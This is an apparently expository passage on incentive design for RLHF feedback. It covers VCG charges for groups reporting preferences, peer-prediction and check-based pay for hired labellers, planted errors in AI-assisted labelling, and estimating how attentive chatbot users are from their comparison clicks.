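Group i's report has no effect on the last term. The first two terms add up to the provider's own objective, calculated with group i's true size and preferences. If group i reports honestly, the provider chooses the model that makes this sum as large as possible. A lie may change which model the provider chooses, but it cannot make the sum larger. This holds whatever the other groups report, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

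An honest group also never loses by taking part. The provider could have trained θ₋ᵢ, so the first two terms add up to at least wᵢvᵢ(θ₋ᵢ) + O(θ₋ᵢ). Group i therefore keeps at least wᵢvᵢ(θ₋ᵢ), which can't be negative. In the example with responses A and B, group 1's lie would raise its value by 0.12 and its charge by 0.17.

The same charge works in the earlier two-labeller example, where labeller 1 values output a at 1/2 and b at 3/4, and labeller 2 values a at 1/2 and b at 0. If both report honestly, the mechanism selects a. Without labeller 2 it would select b, so labeller 2 pays the 1/4 that labeller 1 loses. Without labeller 1 it would still select a, so labeller 1 pays nothing. If labeller 1 exaggerated enough to force b, labeller 2 would lose 1/2, and labeller 1 would have to pay 1/2 for a gain of 1/4.

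The result now depends on how much each labeller cares. If labeller 2 valued a at only 0.1, b would win and labeller 1 would pay 0.1. Labeller 2 could still get a by exaggerating, but would pay 1/4 for something worth 0.1.

With the charges, the mechanism selects the better output but leaves the labellers worse off. After paying, labeller 1 has 1/2 and labeller 2 has 1/4, a total of 3/4. They had 7/8 in total under the mechanism that exaggerated their reports for them and tossed a coin. The provider collects more than the 1/8 they lose, so the labellers benefit only if the money reaches them in another form, for instance by paying for training they would otherwise have to fund.

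### How far the provider can change the charges

Sun and colleagues prove that any other charges that make honesty dominant differ from these only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. This holds if small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the model, as they do under the usual penalty.

A group with either of two almost identical sets of preferences must not gain by reporting the other, so the difference between the two charges must almost exactly match the difference in how much the group values the two resulting models. A series of such small changes connects any two reward models, so the difference between their charges is fixed too. Group sizes change only in whole numbers, but a group that likes all responses equally gets the same model whatever its size, which connects the reports for different sizes. Only the overall level of the charges can still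 be chosen.

The provider can therefore add a flat fee or discount, but it can't scale the charges to fit the training bill. If it halved them in the two-labeller example, labeller 1 would pay 1/4 for forcing b, the same amount it gained, and if it cut them by more than half, labeller 1 would profit from lying. Adding a flat fee of 1/8 per labeller would cover a bill of 1/2 in this example, but with other preferences the same fee would raise too much or too little.

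The method also requires an objective that adds up the groups' values, so it doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF, whose objective depends only on the least satisfied group. In general, charges that make honesty dominant exist only if the training rule satisfies a condition called cycle monotonicity. In the simplest case, this means that for any two types a group might have, swapping the models that the rule would train for them must not raise the two types' combined value.

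### Measurement error and extra training runs

The provider will seldom know a group's preferences exactly. Sun and colleagues show that if the provider measures every score to within ε of the group's report, group i can gain at most 2wᵢε by lying about its reward model. For a group of 100 people whose scores are accurate to within 0.01, this limit is 2, while the best possible model would be worth 100 to the group.

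To calculate the charges, the provider has to train an extra model for each group, leaving out that group's report, so ten groups require ten extra runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can instead use versions of the model saved during the main run, which needs no further training. But those versions depend on the group's own report, so honesty is no longer exactly optimal, although a group would find this hard to exploit. Alternatively, the provider can train the extra models for less time. Honesty stays optimal because each extra model is still trained without the group's report, but some charges may be negative, in which case the provider has to pay the group.

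Groups have to trust the provider to calculate their charges correctly. Each charge depends on other groups' reports and on a model that nobody uses, and a provider that keeps the money would gain by overstating the charge.

### How much lying costs in simulations

Sun and colleagues tested the charges on versions of Llama-2 7B, an open language model. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. In another, the groups wanted faithful and high-quality summaries of Reddit posts. To avoid a new training run for every set of reports, the provider chose among mixtures of models that had each been trained for a single reward. A group could lie by inflating its size or by reporting its own reward minus part of the other group's. Both lies made the resulting model more valuable to the group, but after subtracting the charge, the group was always best off reporting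 honestly.

A further calculation used published scores for three groups that wanted helpfulness, harmlessness and humour and had 3, 2 and 1 members. The first group's results depended on the size it reported:

| Reported size | Value to the group | Charge | Left after the charge | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half the true size | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| true size | 2.66 | 2.09 | 0.57 | 3.08 |
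| 1.5 times the true size | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |

An honest group pays more than three quarters of what the model is worth to it, because most of what it wants leaves the other groups worse off. Larger lies can be much more expensive. With groups of size 4, 5 and 3, the first group could raise its value from 1.05 to 4.00 by tripling its reported size, but it would pay 6.51.

A group loses very little by slightly misreporting its preferences. In a simulation with five groups and ten responses, one group moved part of its score from its least favourite response to its favourite. Moving 0.001 left the group about 0.00001 worse off after the charge, and moving twice as much roughly quadrupled the loss. A group therefore has good reason not to exaggerate wildly but little reason to measure its preferences precisely. Because the groups were simulated, these figures measure incentives but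 don't show how real organisations would respond to them.

### Costs for labellers who report probabilities

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to individual labellers who give each answer a probability instead of choosing one. Suppose one labeller gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, and everyone else gives A 20% and B 80%. One way to pool these opinions is to take the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescale the results to add up to 100%. If everyone reports honestly, A gets 33%. If the first labeller instead claims 87% for A and 13% for B, the pooled figure for A rises to about 60%, which is what that labeller wanted.

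Park and colleagues assume that labellers want the pooled opinion to be close to their own. Their rule chooses the opinion with the smallest total distance from the labellers' reports and charges each labeller for the extra distance that their report imposes on the others. They show that a family of pooling rules work this way, each with its own measure of distance.

The plain average is one of them when distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose one labeller gives A 60% and two others give it 20%, so the honest average is 33%. If the first labeller claims 100%, the average rises to 47%. The distance between that labeller's true preference and the average falls by 0.11, but the labeller's charge rises by 0.22.

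The calculation treats a unit of distance as worth the same amount of money to every labeller. In their experiments, Park and colleagues don't test the costs on anyone. They suggest that a government could impose the costs as a tax if it required everyone to share one model, or that a large developer could build them into labellers' pay.

### Charges based on comparisons

A group or labeller may not be able to put numbers on their preferences. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, estimate these numbers from comparisons. Their main example is an electricity grid whose operator asks households to adjust their heating or cooling when power is short. Each household answers K questions about which of two adjustments it prefers. The operator uses the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate each household's costs,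 chooses the adjustments with the lowest total cost, and calculates VCG payments from the estimates.

With probability at least 1 − δ, a household can gain no more by answering falsely than an amount of order

d × √(log(1/δ)/K),

leaving out logarithms of K, where d is the number of features that determine its costs. The limit holds for any pattern of false answers and whatever the other households do. The proof adapts the one for exact reports. If the operator knew an honest household's costs exactly, lying would gain it nothing, so any gain must come from the error in estimating how much better one adjustment is than another. To halve the limit, the operator has to ask four times as many questions. It can repeat a small set of pairs, at most 210 of them for 20 features.

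The median method's limit shrinks at the same rate, but Landolt and colleagues don't have to assume that features can be set independently, because the payments remove the incentive to lie. In their simulations, true cost parameters ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. After 1,000 questions, a household that overstated its parameters by 0.2 gained at most 0.01 under VCG payments, compared with up to 0.22 if the operator paid each household its estimated cost.

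### What a reward is worth in money

A charge can offset a gain only if both are on the same scale, and comparisons alone don't show how much a preference is worth in money. A labeller who always picks the same answer may care a great deal about it, or may just choose carefully. Landolt and colleagues suggest offering people the same option with two different payments and recording how often they take the larger one, which indicates how randomly they choose. But people will take the larger sum almost every time, even if they waver between two chatbot answers. The test would then make their preferences between answers seem worth almost no money. Attaching payments to two different answers, which the method also allows, would be more informative.

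Sun and colleagues assume that a unit of rescaled reward is worth one unit of money to every member of every group. A group that values it more can gain by lying. Suppose it is worth two units to the first group in the table. If the group reports honestly, it is left with 5.32 − 2.09 = 3.23, but if it overstates its size by half, it is left with 6.00 − 2.50 = 3.50. The provider could avoid this by letting groups report values in money. But a rich hospital might pay ten times as much as a poor one for the same improvement in care, and it would then have ten times the influence.

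### Second accounts and private agreements

The proof compares one participant's honest report with that participant's lies, so it doesn't cover people who act together or take part twice. Suppose labeller 1 in the two-labeller example opens a second account, and each account reports weights of (0.45, −0.89), which put b ahead of a by 0.56. Labeller 2's honest report puts a ahead by 0.50, so b would win with either account alone. Neither account changes the result by itself, so neither pays, and labeller 1 gets for free the output that would otherwise cost 1/2.

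Two real labellers who prefer b could do the same by agreement. Neither would gain by breaking the agreement, whereas labellers who trade support under the median method would. A provider can rule out invented groups and inflated sizes by checking that a hospital exists and how many staff it has, but these checks can't rule out a private agreement between two hospitals. A few groups that deal with one another regularly may find such an agreement easy to reach.

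### Charging people who expect wages

Departments and hospitals have budgets and would have to share the training bill anyway, so a charge is a natural way to divide it. If the groups belong to one company, the money also stays within the company. Individual labellers normally expect to be paid, but the developer can pay a flat wage and deduct the charge. The wage doesn't depend on the report, so honesty remains optimal. With a wage of 1/2 in the two-labeller example, labeller 1 would take home 1/2 and labeller 2 would take home 1/4, while forcing b would cost labeller 1 the whole wage. Landolt and colleagues likewise pay households a fixed amount per question, whatever they answer, in a version of their scheme with repeated rounds.

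Labeller 2 might still see the deduction as a fine for an honest answer. The developer also pays more in wages than it collects, and Landolt and colleagues list possible revenue losses as a known weakness of VCG payments.

The scheme gives the wrong incentive to a hired labeller who will never use the model. A report that changes the model can only add a charge, so the labeller keeps the full wage by reporting that all answers are equally good. That report is honest about what the labeller wants from the model, but the developer was paying for a judgement of which answer is better.

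## Paying hired labellers for agreement and for checked answers

Hired labellers who earn a flat wage and will never use the model have no reason to read the answers. The developer can't just pay them for correct labels, because most pairs of answers have no agreed correct label. It can either pay labellers according to how their labels relate to one another's, which is called peer prediction, or check some of the labels separately.

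The simplest form of peer prediction pays two labellers when they agree. This rewards lying when one answer is more popular. Suppose the developer asks whether a response is acceptable, and 80% of labellers think it is. A labeller who disagrees might still expect 60% of the others to call it acceptable, and would then be more likely to be paid for saying the same.

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed turning each labeller's report into a forecast of what another labeller will report. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) analyses this scheme for questions with two possible answers. In the example, labellers who like the response expect 85% of the others to accept it, and those who dislike it expect 60%. The developer enters a forecast of 85% for anyone who reports "acceptable" and 60% for anyone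 who reports "unacceptable", then pays by a formula that rewards accurate forecasts. Under one standard formula, a labeller who dislikes the response earns 0.52 on average for saying so and 0.40 for lying. As in the converted auction, the developer does the calculation for the participants, so it has to know the prior.

Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone says "acceptable" without reading, each labeller earns 0.96, while honest labellers earn 0.70 on average. Kong and colleagues show how to adjust the scheme so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium. Their method also uses the prior and requires one answer to be more common than the other, which is unlikely for comparisons if the developer shuffles which response appears first.

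### A bonus for matching one labeller and a penalty for matching another

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) designs a payment for comparisons that doesn't use the prior. Suppose labeller 1 compares answers A and B. The developer finds a third answer, C, that labeller 2 has compared with B and labeller 3 has compared with A. The three pairs are written in the order A–B, C–B and C–A, and two labellers match if both choose the first answer in their pair or both choose the second. Labeller 1 earns 2 units for matching labeller 2 and loses 2 units for matching labeller 3.

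| Labeller 2 chooses | Labeller 3 chooses | Labeller 1's pay for A | Labeller 1's pay for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | A over C | +2 | −2 |
| C over B | C over A | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | A over C | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | C over A | −2 | +2 |

Answer C is the common point of comparison for A and B. Labeller 1 gains money by choosing A over B if the others rank A above C and C above B, and loses money only when the three choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

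The proof that honesty is best relies on a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C by a larger majority than in either of those comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula has this property. The property implies that, however good C is, it is more likely to beat the worse of A and B than the better one.

Before reading, labeller 1 has no reason to expect either answer to be better. If they prefer A after reading, A is more likely to be the better answer, so labeller 2 is more likely than labeller 3 to choose C. Therefore, if the other labellers are honest, choosing A has a positive expected payment and choosing B a negative one, which makes honesty strictly better than lying.

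For example, suppose labeller 1 prefers A, and reporting A would match labeller 2's answer with probability 0.6 and labeller 3's with probability 0.4. On average, the honest answer then earns 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 units and the opposite answer earns −0.4, so the honest answer earns 0.8 units more.

These rates are close to the best possible. If A is better than B, then C is equally likely to rank above both, between them or below both. C beats B in two of these three cases and A in one, so even labellers who never make a mistake would produce rates of only 0.67 and 0.33. Labellers who pick the better answer 89% of the time would produce rates of 0.6 and 0.4.

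Chen, Feng and Yu assume that labellers care only about pay, and leave out effort. A labeller who clicks at random earns nothing on average, while an honest one gains 0.4 units. If comparing two answers takes effort worth 20 cents, a unit has to be worth more than 50 cents for the honest labeller's gain to exceed the effort. At 50 cents a unit, a labeller can lose a dollar on a single comparison. The developer could prevent losses by adding a dollar to every payment, but honest labellers would then earn $1.20 on average and random clickers $1.00.

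The developer also needs more comparisons, because for every pair of answers, labellers must have compared both with the same third answer. Chen, Feng and Yu show how to add the missing pairs to any list, making the list at most six times as long.

### What labellers still have to believe

The developer only needs to know who compared which pair. It doesn't need to know how good the answers are, how often labellers make mistakes or what labellers believe about the answers' quality. Honest reporting is an equilibrium under every prior that fits the model, so the developer doesn't have to simulate anyone's strategy.

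Chen, Feng and Yu also prove that any payment making honesty strictly best whenever labeller 2 is the more likely match must be a scaled version of theirs, plus an amount that labeller 1's answer can't affect.

However, labellers must share a prior, expect the others to be honest and care only about average pay. The shared prior is the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice, according to *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. The paper proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for differences in their priors.

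The model also assumes that labellers are interchangeable judges of the same underlying quality. Suppose instead that answers differ only in bluntness, that 80% of labellers prefer the warmer answer and 20% the blunter one, and that everyone knows these proportions. A labeller in the minority compares a blunt answer, A, with a warm answer, B. If a third answer, C, is equally likely to be the bluntest, the middle or the warmest of the three, an honest choice of A matches labeller 2 40% of the time and labeller 3 60% of the time. The labeller then loses 0.4 units on average by being honest and gains 0.4 by lying. Labellers in the majority still gain by being honest, so the minority's preference would not show up in the data.

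Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge that the model may fail when preferences are polarised. Their example is a buyer who wants the newest phone features but whose pay depends on two buyers who value stability and low prices. They expect the model to suit judgements of the quality of language models' outputs better than political opinions, because people largely agree about quality.

### Tests on sushi and music

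Chen, Feng and Yu calculated what people in existing datasets would have earned under the scheme for the choices they had made. The first dataset contains rankings of ten kinds of sushi. To limit differences in taste, they used 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan and had spent more than five minutes on the ranking. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other women at random 100 times, and averaged the payments.

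More than 75% of the women had a positive average. When the researchers replaced everyone's answers with coin tosses, about half did. When they replaced only one woman's answers at a time, the random answers again earned less than the real ones.

Some of the women would have earned nothing or lost money by answering honestly, probably because they had unusual tastes. Bad luck is unlikely to be the cause, since for someone who expects 0.4 units per comparison, an average over 100 draws would almost never fall below zero.

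The second test used 1,892 members of the music site Last.fm and asked whether each listened to Lady Gaga. Members earned a bonus for matching a friend and paid a penalty for matching someone who wasn't a friend, since friends tend to have similar tastes. Members earned an average of 0.37 units with their real answers and almost nothing with random ones. With real answers, 76% of members earned more in bonuses than they lost in penalties. A developer who knew which labellers had similar tastes could likewise pay each a bonus for matching a similar labeller, which might protect a minority from losing money by being honest.

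Nobody in either dataset answered to earn these payments. The tests show that real preferences are similar enough for honest answers to earn more on average, but not that the payments would make people answer honestly.

### Reversed answers, ignored questions and visible shortcuts

If all labellers deliberately click on the answer they like less, their choices match as often as before, so their pay doesn't change. This is also an equilibrium, and it would train the reward model to score worse answers higher. Chen, Feng and Yu cite a proof that, without further knowledge of the prior, no scheme can pay honest labellers strictly more than labellers who all reverse their choices. Labellers would have to agree to do this, though, and a few questions with obvious answers would expose them.

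Labellers can also all ignore the question, for example by clicking at random. No labeller can then gain by reading it, so this is also an equilibrium, but it pays zero on average. Among equilibria in which all labellers use the same strategy, honesty pays strictly more than any other except the full reversal. Equilibria in which labellers use different strategies could pay more but would be harder to coordinate.

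The theorem covers only strategies that turn a labeller's preference into a click, but real labellers can also base their clicks on visible features of the answers, such as length. Suppose they all click on the longer answer. The longer of two answers is likely to be longer than a third as well, so each labeller matches the bonus labeller 67% of the time and the penalty labeller 33% of the time. Each earns an average of 0.67 units without reading, compared with 0.4 for careful reading at 89% accuracy. Nobody gains by being the only one to read, so this is also an equilibrium. Labellers may reach it without coordinating, because length is an obvious shortcut.

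Manyika and colleagues include effort in their model and define three properties that a payment scheme should have: uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, ω-Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility and effort competitiveness. As the names suggest, the first concerns equilibria in which labellers answer without information, the second concerns honesty as a best reply, and the third concerns the reward for effort. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement and hope to prove that it has all three properties.

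*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) introduced the Correlated Agreement mechanism, which guarantees that honesty pays strictly more than any strategy of reporting without forming an opinion. One version estimates the necessary statistics from labellers' reports on many tasks, so the developer needs no prior knowledge, but its guarantee is only approximate. The mechanism was designed for tasks that are alike before anyone labels them. Chen, Feng and Yu argue that comparisons aren't alike in this way, because choosing A over B and B over C makes choosing A over C more likely.

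### Agreement on whole rankings

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, return to paying for simple agreement. Each labeller ranks several answers, and their pay rises with the number of pairs they put in the same order as one randomly chosen colleague. Paying for agreement failed in the earlier example because "acceptable" was the popular report. When labellers compare answers that all seem equally promising in advance, neither order of a pair is more popular, so a labeller's own opinion is the best guide to a colleague's.

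If labellers are right 89% of the time, two honest answers about the same pair agree 80% of the time. A labeller who is paid 1 unit for agreement and −1 for disagreement therefore earns 0.6 on average by being honest and −0.6 by lying. This margin of 1.2 is larger than that of the bonus-penalty payment, although the labeller has less at risk. But the developer has to ask more than one labeller about the same pair.

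The 2026 scheme also works when some labellers are more accurate than others, and it doesn't assume that they care only about average pay. Whatever amount a labeller hopes to earn, they are at least as likely to reach it by reporting honestly as by lying. This matters to labellers who would accept lower average pay for a more certain income. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) found that no earlier peer-prediction scheme naturally had this property without strong assumptions. A developer can add it to an earlier scheme by turning each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, but pay then often reflects the quality of the work less closely.

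The 2026 scheme still assumes that labellers share an underlying ordering of the items, so minority tastes remain a problem. Its proof that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium also does not cover strategies based on an outside ordering, such as ranking the items by length.

### Expert checks and repeated questions

A developer who doesn't want a labeller's pay to depend on other labellers' answers can check a sample of each labeller's work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. In its model, a labeller answers a share η of the questions carefully and the rest by coin toss, and the developer wants to find out η.

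Developers usually check labels by having an expert answer the same questions. The expert and the labeller agree with probability (1 + cη)/2, where η is the share of questions the labeller answers carefully and c measures how strongly and how similarly the two lean on a typical pair. If careful people divide 70 to 30 on every pair, c is 0.16. A fully careful labeller then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of questions agrees 56.4% of the time. The developer would need about 3,800 checks for this difference to reach two standard errors.

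The other method is to ask the labeller some questions twice. If careful labellers contradict themselves 7% of the time, about as often as the participants in the kidney study, a labeller who is careful on every question gives the same answer 93% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of questions does so 84.4% of the time. About 70 repeated questions are enough to tell the two labellers apart, because a labeller with unusual tastes can still be consistent.

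Expert checks are more informative on pairs of answers with a clear winner. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the fewest checks that could work on four preference datasets, even if the expert knew the true share of people preferring each answer. Three would require 100 to 500 checks per labeller, and the fourth, where most preferences were clear, would require far fewer. A company that could pay for several hundred expert checks per labeller each week could pay the experts to do the labelling instead.

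The case for repeated questions assumes that careless labellers click at random. A labeller who always chooses the longer answer would pass every consistency check without reading, and so would one who lies consistently.

### Bonuses, pay per check and test questions

Liu, Wang and colleagues also study how to base pay on the checks. They compare a bonus for reaching a pass mark with a linear contract, which pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. They measure both against what the company could achieve if it could observe the labeller's care directly. They assume that labellers dislike uncertain pay and find each further increase in care at least as hard as the last. The company must also know enough about how hard labellers find it to take care to predict how they will respond.

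With n checks, the company's shortfall from the benchmark is proportional to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and to 1/n for the linear contract, and no other contract improves on the linear contract's rate. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall by 56% with the bonus and by 75% with the linear contract.

The bonus does worse because it motivates labellers only near the pass mark. Once they are well above it, more care hardly changes their chance of getting the bonus, so they settle at a level of care where they might still fail, and the company has to compensate them for that risk. If labellers cared only about average pay, the company could reach the benchmark with a linear contract and any number of checks.

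Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study bonuses based on test questions that the company mixes into the ordinary work. They derive two criteria for choosing these golden questions. The answer should be nearly certain, because if careful people disagree on a pair, a labeller's answer to it is weak evidence of care. The question should also look like the others, so that labellers can't save their effort for the tests. In an experiment on the survey platform Prolific, questions chosen this way revealed annotators' behaviour better than a traditional attention check that tells people which option to select.

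Golden questions can show whether labellers read the answers, and they would catch anyone who always picks the longer answer, provided the shorter one is clearly better in some of them. But they reward honesty only on pairs where nearly everyone agrees. On a contested pair, a labeller who reads carefully but reports the popular view instead of their own loses no pay. Hired labellers have little reason to misreport this way unless the developer also pays for agreement, though they might if their stake in the model outweighs their pay.

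### Learning the right payments during the work

Checks can also provide the information needed to pay labellers for agreement. In an example from *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025), two labellers sort pictures of cats and tigers. Each is right 90% of the time, half the pictures show cats, and looking at a picture costs a labeller 0.1. If labellers gain 1 for agreeing and lose 1 for disagreeing, an honest labeller earns 0.54 on average after the cost of looking. Guessing earns 0 on average, and looking but reporting the opposite earns −0.74.

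The developer could pay much less. With payments of plus and minus 5/32, an honest labeller earns exactly 0.1 on average, just enough to cover the cost of looking. But if labellers are right only 80% of the time, they earn about 0.06 and stop looking. With payments of plus and minus 1, honest work is still worthwhile at any accuracy above about 66%, so the developer doesn't need to know the labellers' accuracy precisely.

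In Han and colleagues' method, an outside expert first supplies correct answers, and the developer pays labellers for matching them. The developer uses these early reports to estimate how one labeller's observations predict another's. It then pays labellers for agreeing with each other instead, with a safety margin large enough to cover the likely error in the estimates. As more reports arrive, it updates the estimates and shrinks the margin. Labellers have to be honest at every stage, because false reports would distort the estimates that set later payments.

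With high probability, honesty is optimal for every labeller in every round. The total overpayment grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves the average overpayment per task. Han and colleagues prove that no method with the same guarantee can do substantially better.

They tested the method in 1,000 simulated runs, each with a million tasks and three labellers who were always honest. In these runs, lying or guessing would never have paid a labeller more than honesty did. However, the expert had to give correct answers for about the first 100,000 tasks in each run.

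A developer can't get correct answers to questions of taste, so it would have to start with clear-cut pairs and hope that labellers' answers relate to each other in the same way on other pairs. The method also assumes that labellers' accuracy stays roughly constant and that they consider only the current payment. A labeller who planned ahead might accept an early loss to influence the estimates and earn more later.

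### When labellers can lean on AI

Many labelling tools show an AI model's suggested answer, which the labeller can accept or correct. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that paying for accuracy becomes more expensive as these suggestions improve. A labeller's effort changes the final answer only when the AI is wrong, so there is less to gain from checking a better AI.

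In the simplest example, a labeller chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs them e²/2 and gives them a chance e of catching a wrong suggestion. A labeller who receives R for each correct answer chooses e = Rp, where p is the probability that the AI is wrong. For an effort of 0.5, the developer must pay 5 per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The developer pays almost all of this money for answers that the AI got right by itself.

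More elaborate payments don't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on accuracy and a correct answer never lowers it, the cost of maintaining a given level of effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. This result covers random spot checks, ordinary golden questions and payment for agreement with independent colleagues. Agreement becomes even less useful when labellers all use the same AI, because they can match one another by accepting its suggestions, just as they could by choosing the longer answer.

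Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors. On a random share ρ of tasks, the developer shows a suggestion it knows is wrong and pays a bonus b to anyone who corrects it. In the example, a labeller who cares only about average pay chooses effort e = ρb, whatever the AI's error rate. With planted errors on 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, effort is again 0.5, and the developer pays an average of 0.25 per task in bonuses.

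Labellers must not be able to spot the planted errors without checking the answer. Yin and colleagues propose altering correct suggestions or reusing real AI mistakes that people have already corrected. Reused mistakes look more natural, but the developer may not have enough of them.

They tested the scheme on an election survey and on protein data, where the aim was to estimate a quantity from a limited number of labels. Combined with a method for choosing which items to label, the scheme cost about 80% less on the survey and 70% less on the protein data than the alternatives for the same precision. The labellers were simulated and chose their effort by the formula above.

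The scheme assumes that every task has a correct answer. In preference labelling, the developer could plant errors only in pairs that nearly everyone agrees on, so a labeller who recognised such pairs could accept the AI's suggestion on all the others. If labellers consult their own chatbots, the developer can't plant errors and would have to find tasks that those chatbots get wrong. Yin and colleagues warn that adding such tasks may make the data less representative.

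## Estimating how users answer in a chatbot's comparison mode

A developer can mix test questions or planted errors into the work of hired labellers, but not into conversations that users start themselves. Users still supply labels in these conversations. For example, ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses and asks the user to pick the better one. Users know best what they wanted from the answer, but they have no incentive to choose carefully and may click at random.

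*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes estimating each user's carefulness from their clicks. This suggests that a designer who can't work out from theory how labellers turn preferences into clicks might learn it from data.

### Attention and the stronger model

The developer generates the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. Careful users should pick the stronger model's response more often than not, while users who click at random pick it half the time. In Cai and Li's formula, the probability that user j picks the stronger model's response is

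1/2 + ηⱼ × (μ − 1/2).

The stronger model's win rate, μ, is the share of comparisons it would win if everyone chose carefully. The user's attentiveness, ηⱼ, ranges from 0 for choosing at random to 1 for choosing with full care. If μ is 0.9, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model's response 90% of the time, and a user with attentiveness 0.25 picks it 60% of the time.

To estimate attentiveness, Cai and Li use expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden quantities:

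1. Guess how attentiveness is distributed among users. For example, half might have 0.25 and half might have 1.
2. For each user, calculate how probable each level is, given this guess and the user's choices.
3. Replace the guess with the distribution that best fits these probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.
5. Keep a user's data only if their attentiveness is very likely, say with 95% probability, to be above a chosen threshold.

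Suppose μ is 0.9 and a user picks the stronger model's response 40 times out of 50. Under the initial guess, the probability that this user is attentive is 91%. If the developer estimates from everyone's choices that 80% of users are attentive, that probability rises to 98% and the developer keeps the user's data. A user who picks the stronger model's response only 35 times has a less than 1% probability of being attentive.

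### Two explanations for the same 60%

The method has an identification problem because different explanations predict exactly the same data. In Cai and Li's example, a user picks the stronger model's response 60% of the time. This could mean that the user is fully attentive and the stronger model wins 60% of careful comparisons, or that the stronger model wins all of them and the user's attentiveness is only 0.2. The formula gives 60% in both cases, so collecting more clicks doesn't help tell them apart.

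Cai and Li avoid the problem by assuming that μ is the same for every user and that the developer knows it. They suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate μ by labelling a few tens of comparisons. With 30 comparisons and a true win rate of 0.75, the standard error would be about 0.08. A developer whose estimate was too high by that much would put a fully attentive user's attentiveness at 0.76.

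Such an error matters less if the developer only wants to rank users. When everyone has made the same number of choices, the ranking depends only on how often each user picked the stronger model's response. In Cai and Li's simulations, treating μ as unknown hardly affected how well the method identified the more attentive half of users.

They also prove that the method can recover an unknown μ if all users share it and the distribution of attentiveness has a suitable known shape. The shape is an assumption, and without it, different values of μ can produce the same choices. For example, if users have just two levels of attentiveness, 0.4 and 0.8, and μ is 0.75, they make the same choices as users with levels of 0.25 and 0.5 would if μ were 0.9.

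If μ can differ freely between users, their choices aren't enough to distinguish it from attentiveness. Cai and Li suggest grouping users who ask about similar subjects, such as doctoral students in chemistry, or using an existing reward model to estimate a win rate for each user's prompts. Grouping assumes that careful users in a group favour the stronger model equally often, and the reward model's scores may not match the user's tastes.

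### Tests on simulated users

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, who made up to 50 comparisons each. A published reward model stood in for a careful person's judgement. On each comparison, a user with attentiveness η followed the reward model with probability η and otherwise chose at random. They then trained language models by direct preference optimisation, either on all the data or on the data from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its starting model in all eight settings, by between 1 and 8 percentage points.

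The benefit depended on the gap between the two models that wrote the responses:

| Models that wrote the responses | μ | Win rate, all data | Win rate, filtered | Win rate, filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the same model writes both responses, careful and careless users each pick either response half the time, so the filter cannot tell the two groups apart. A wide gap in quality between the responses makes careless users easier to find, but Cai and Li warn that very poor rejected responses can make the training data less useful.

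The same reward model simulated the users and scored the trained models, and the careless users answered at random, exactly as the formula assumes. The tests therefore show that the method can remove random answers, but not that it can find careful people among real users.

Real people's answers can be unstable for other reasons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined repeated and similar items in two datasets of human ratings. In one dataset, the typical annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. Someone with no stable preference about a reply has no type to report on that question, so a designer has no strategy to estimate.

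### Any preferences can explain any behaviour

The 60% example is a simple case of a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study an observer who knows exactly how a person behaves and wants to infer their reward function. The observer also has to infer the person's planner, the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. In labelling, the planner is the labeller's strategy.

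They prove that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. A labeller who always clicks on the more cautious answer may like caution and pick their favourite, may dislike caution and pick the answer they like less, or may have no preference and click out of habit.

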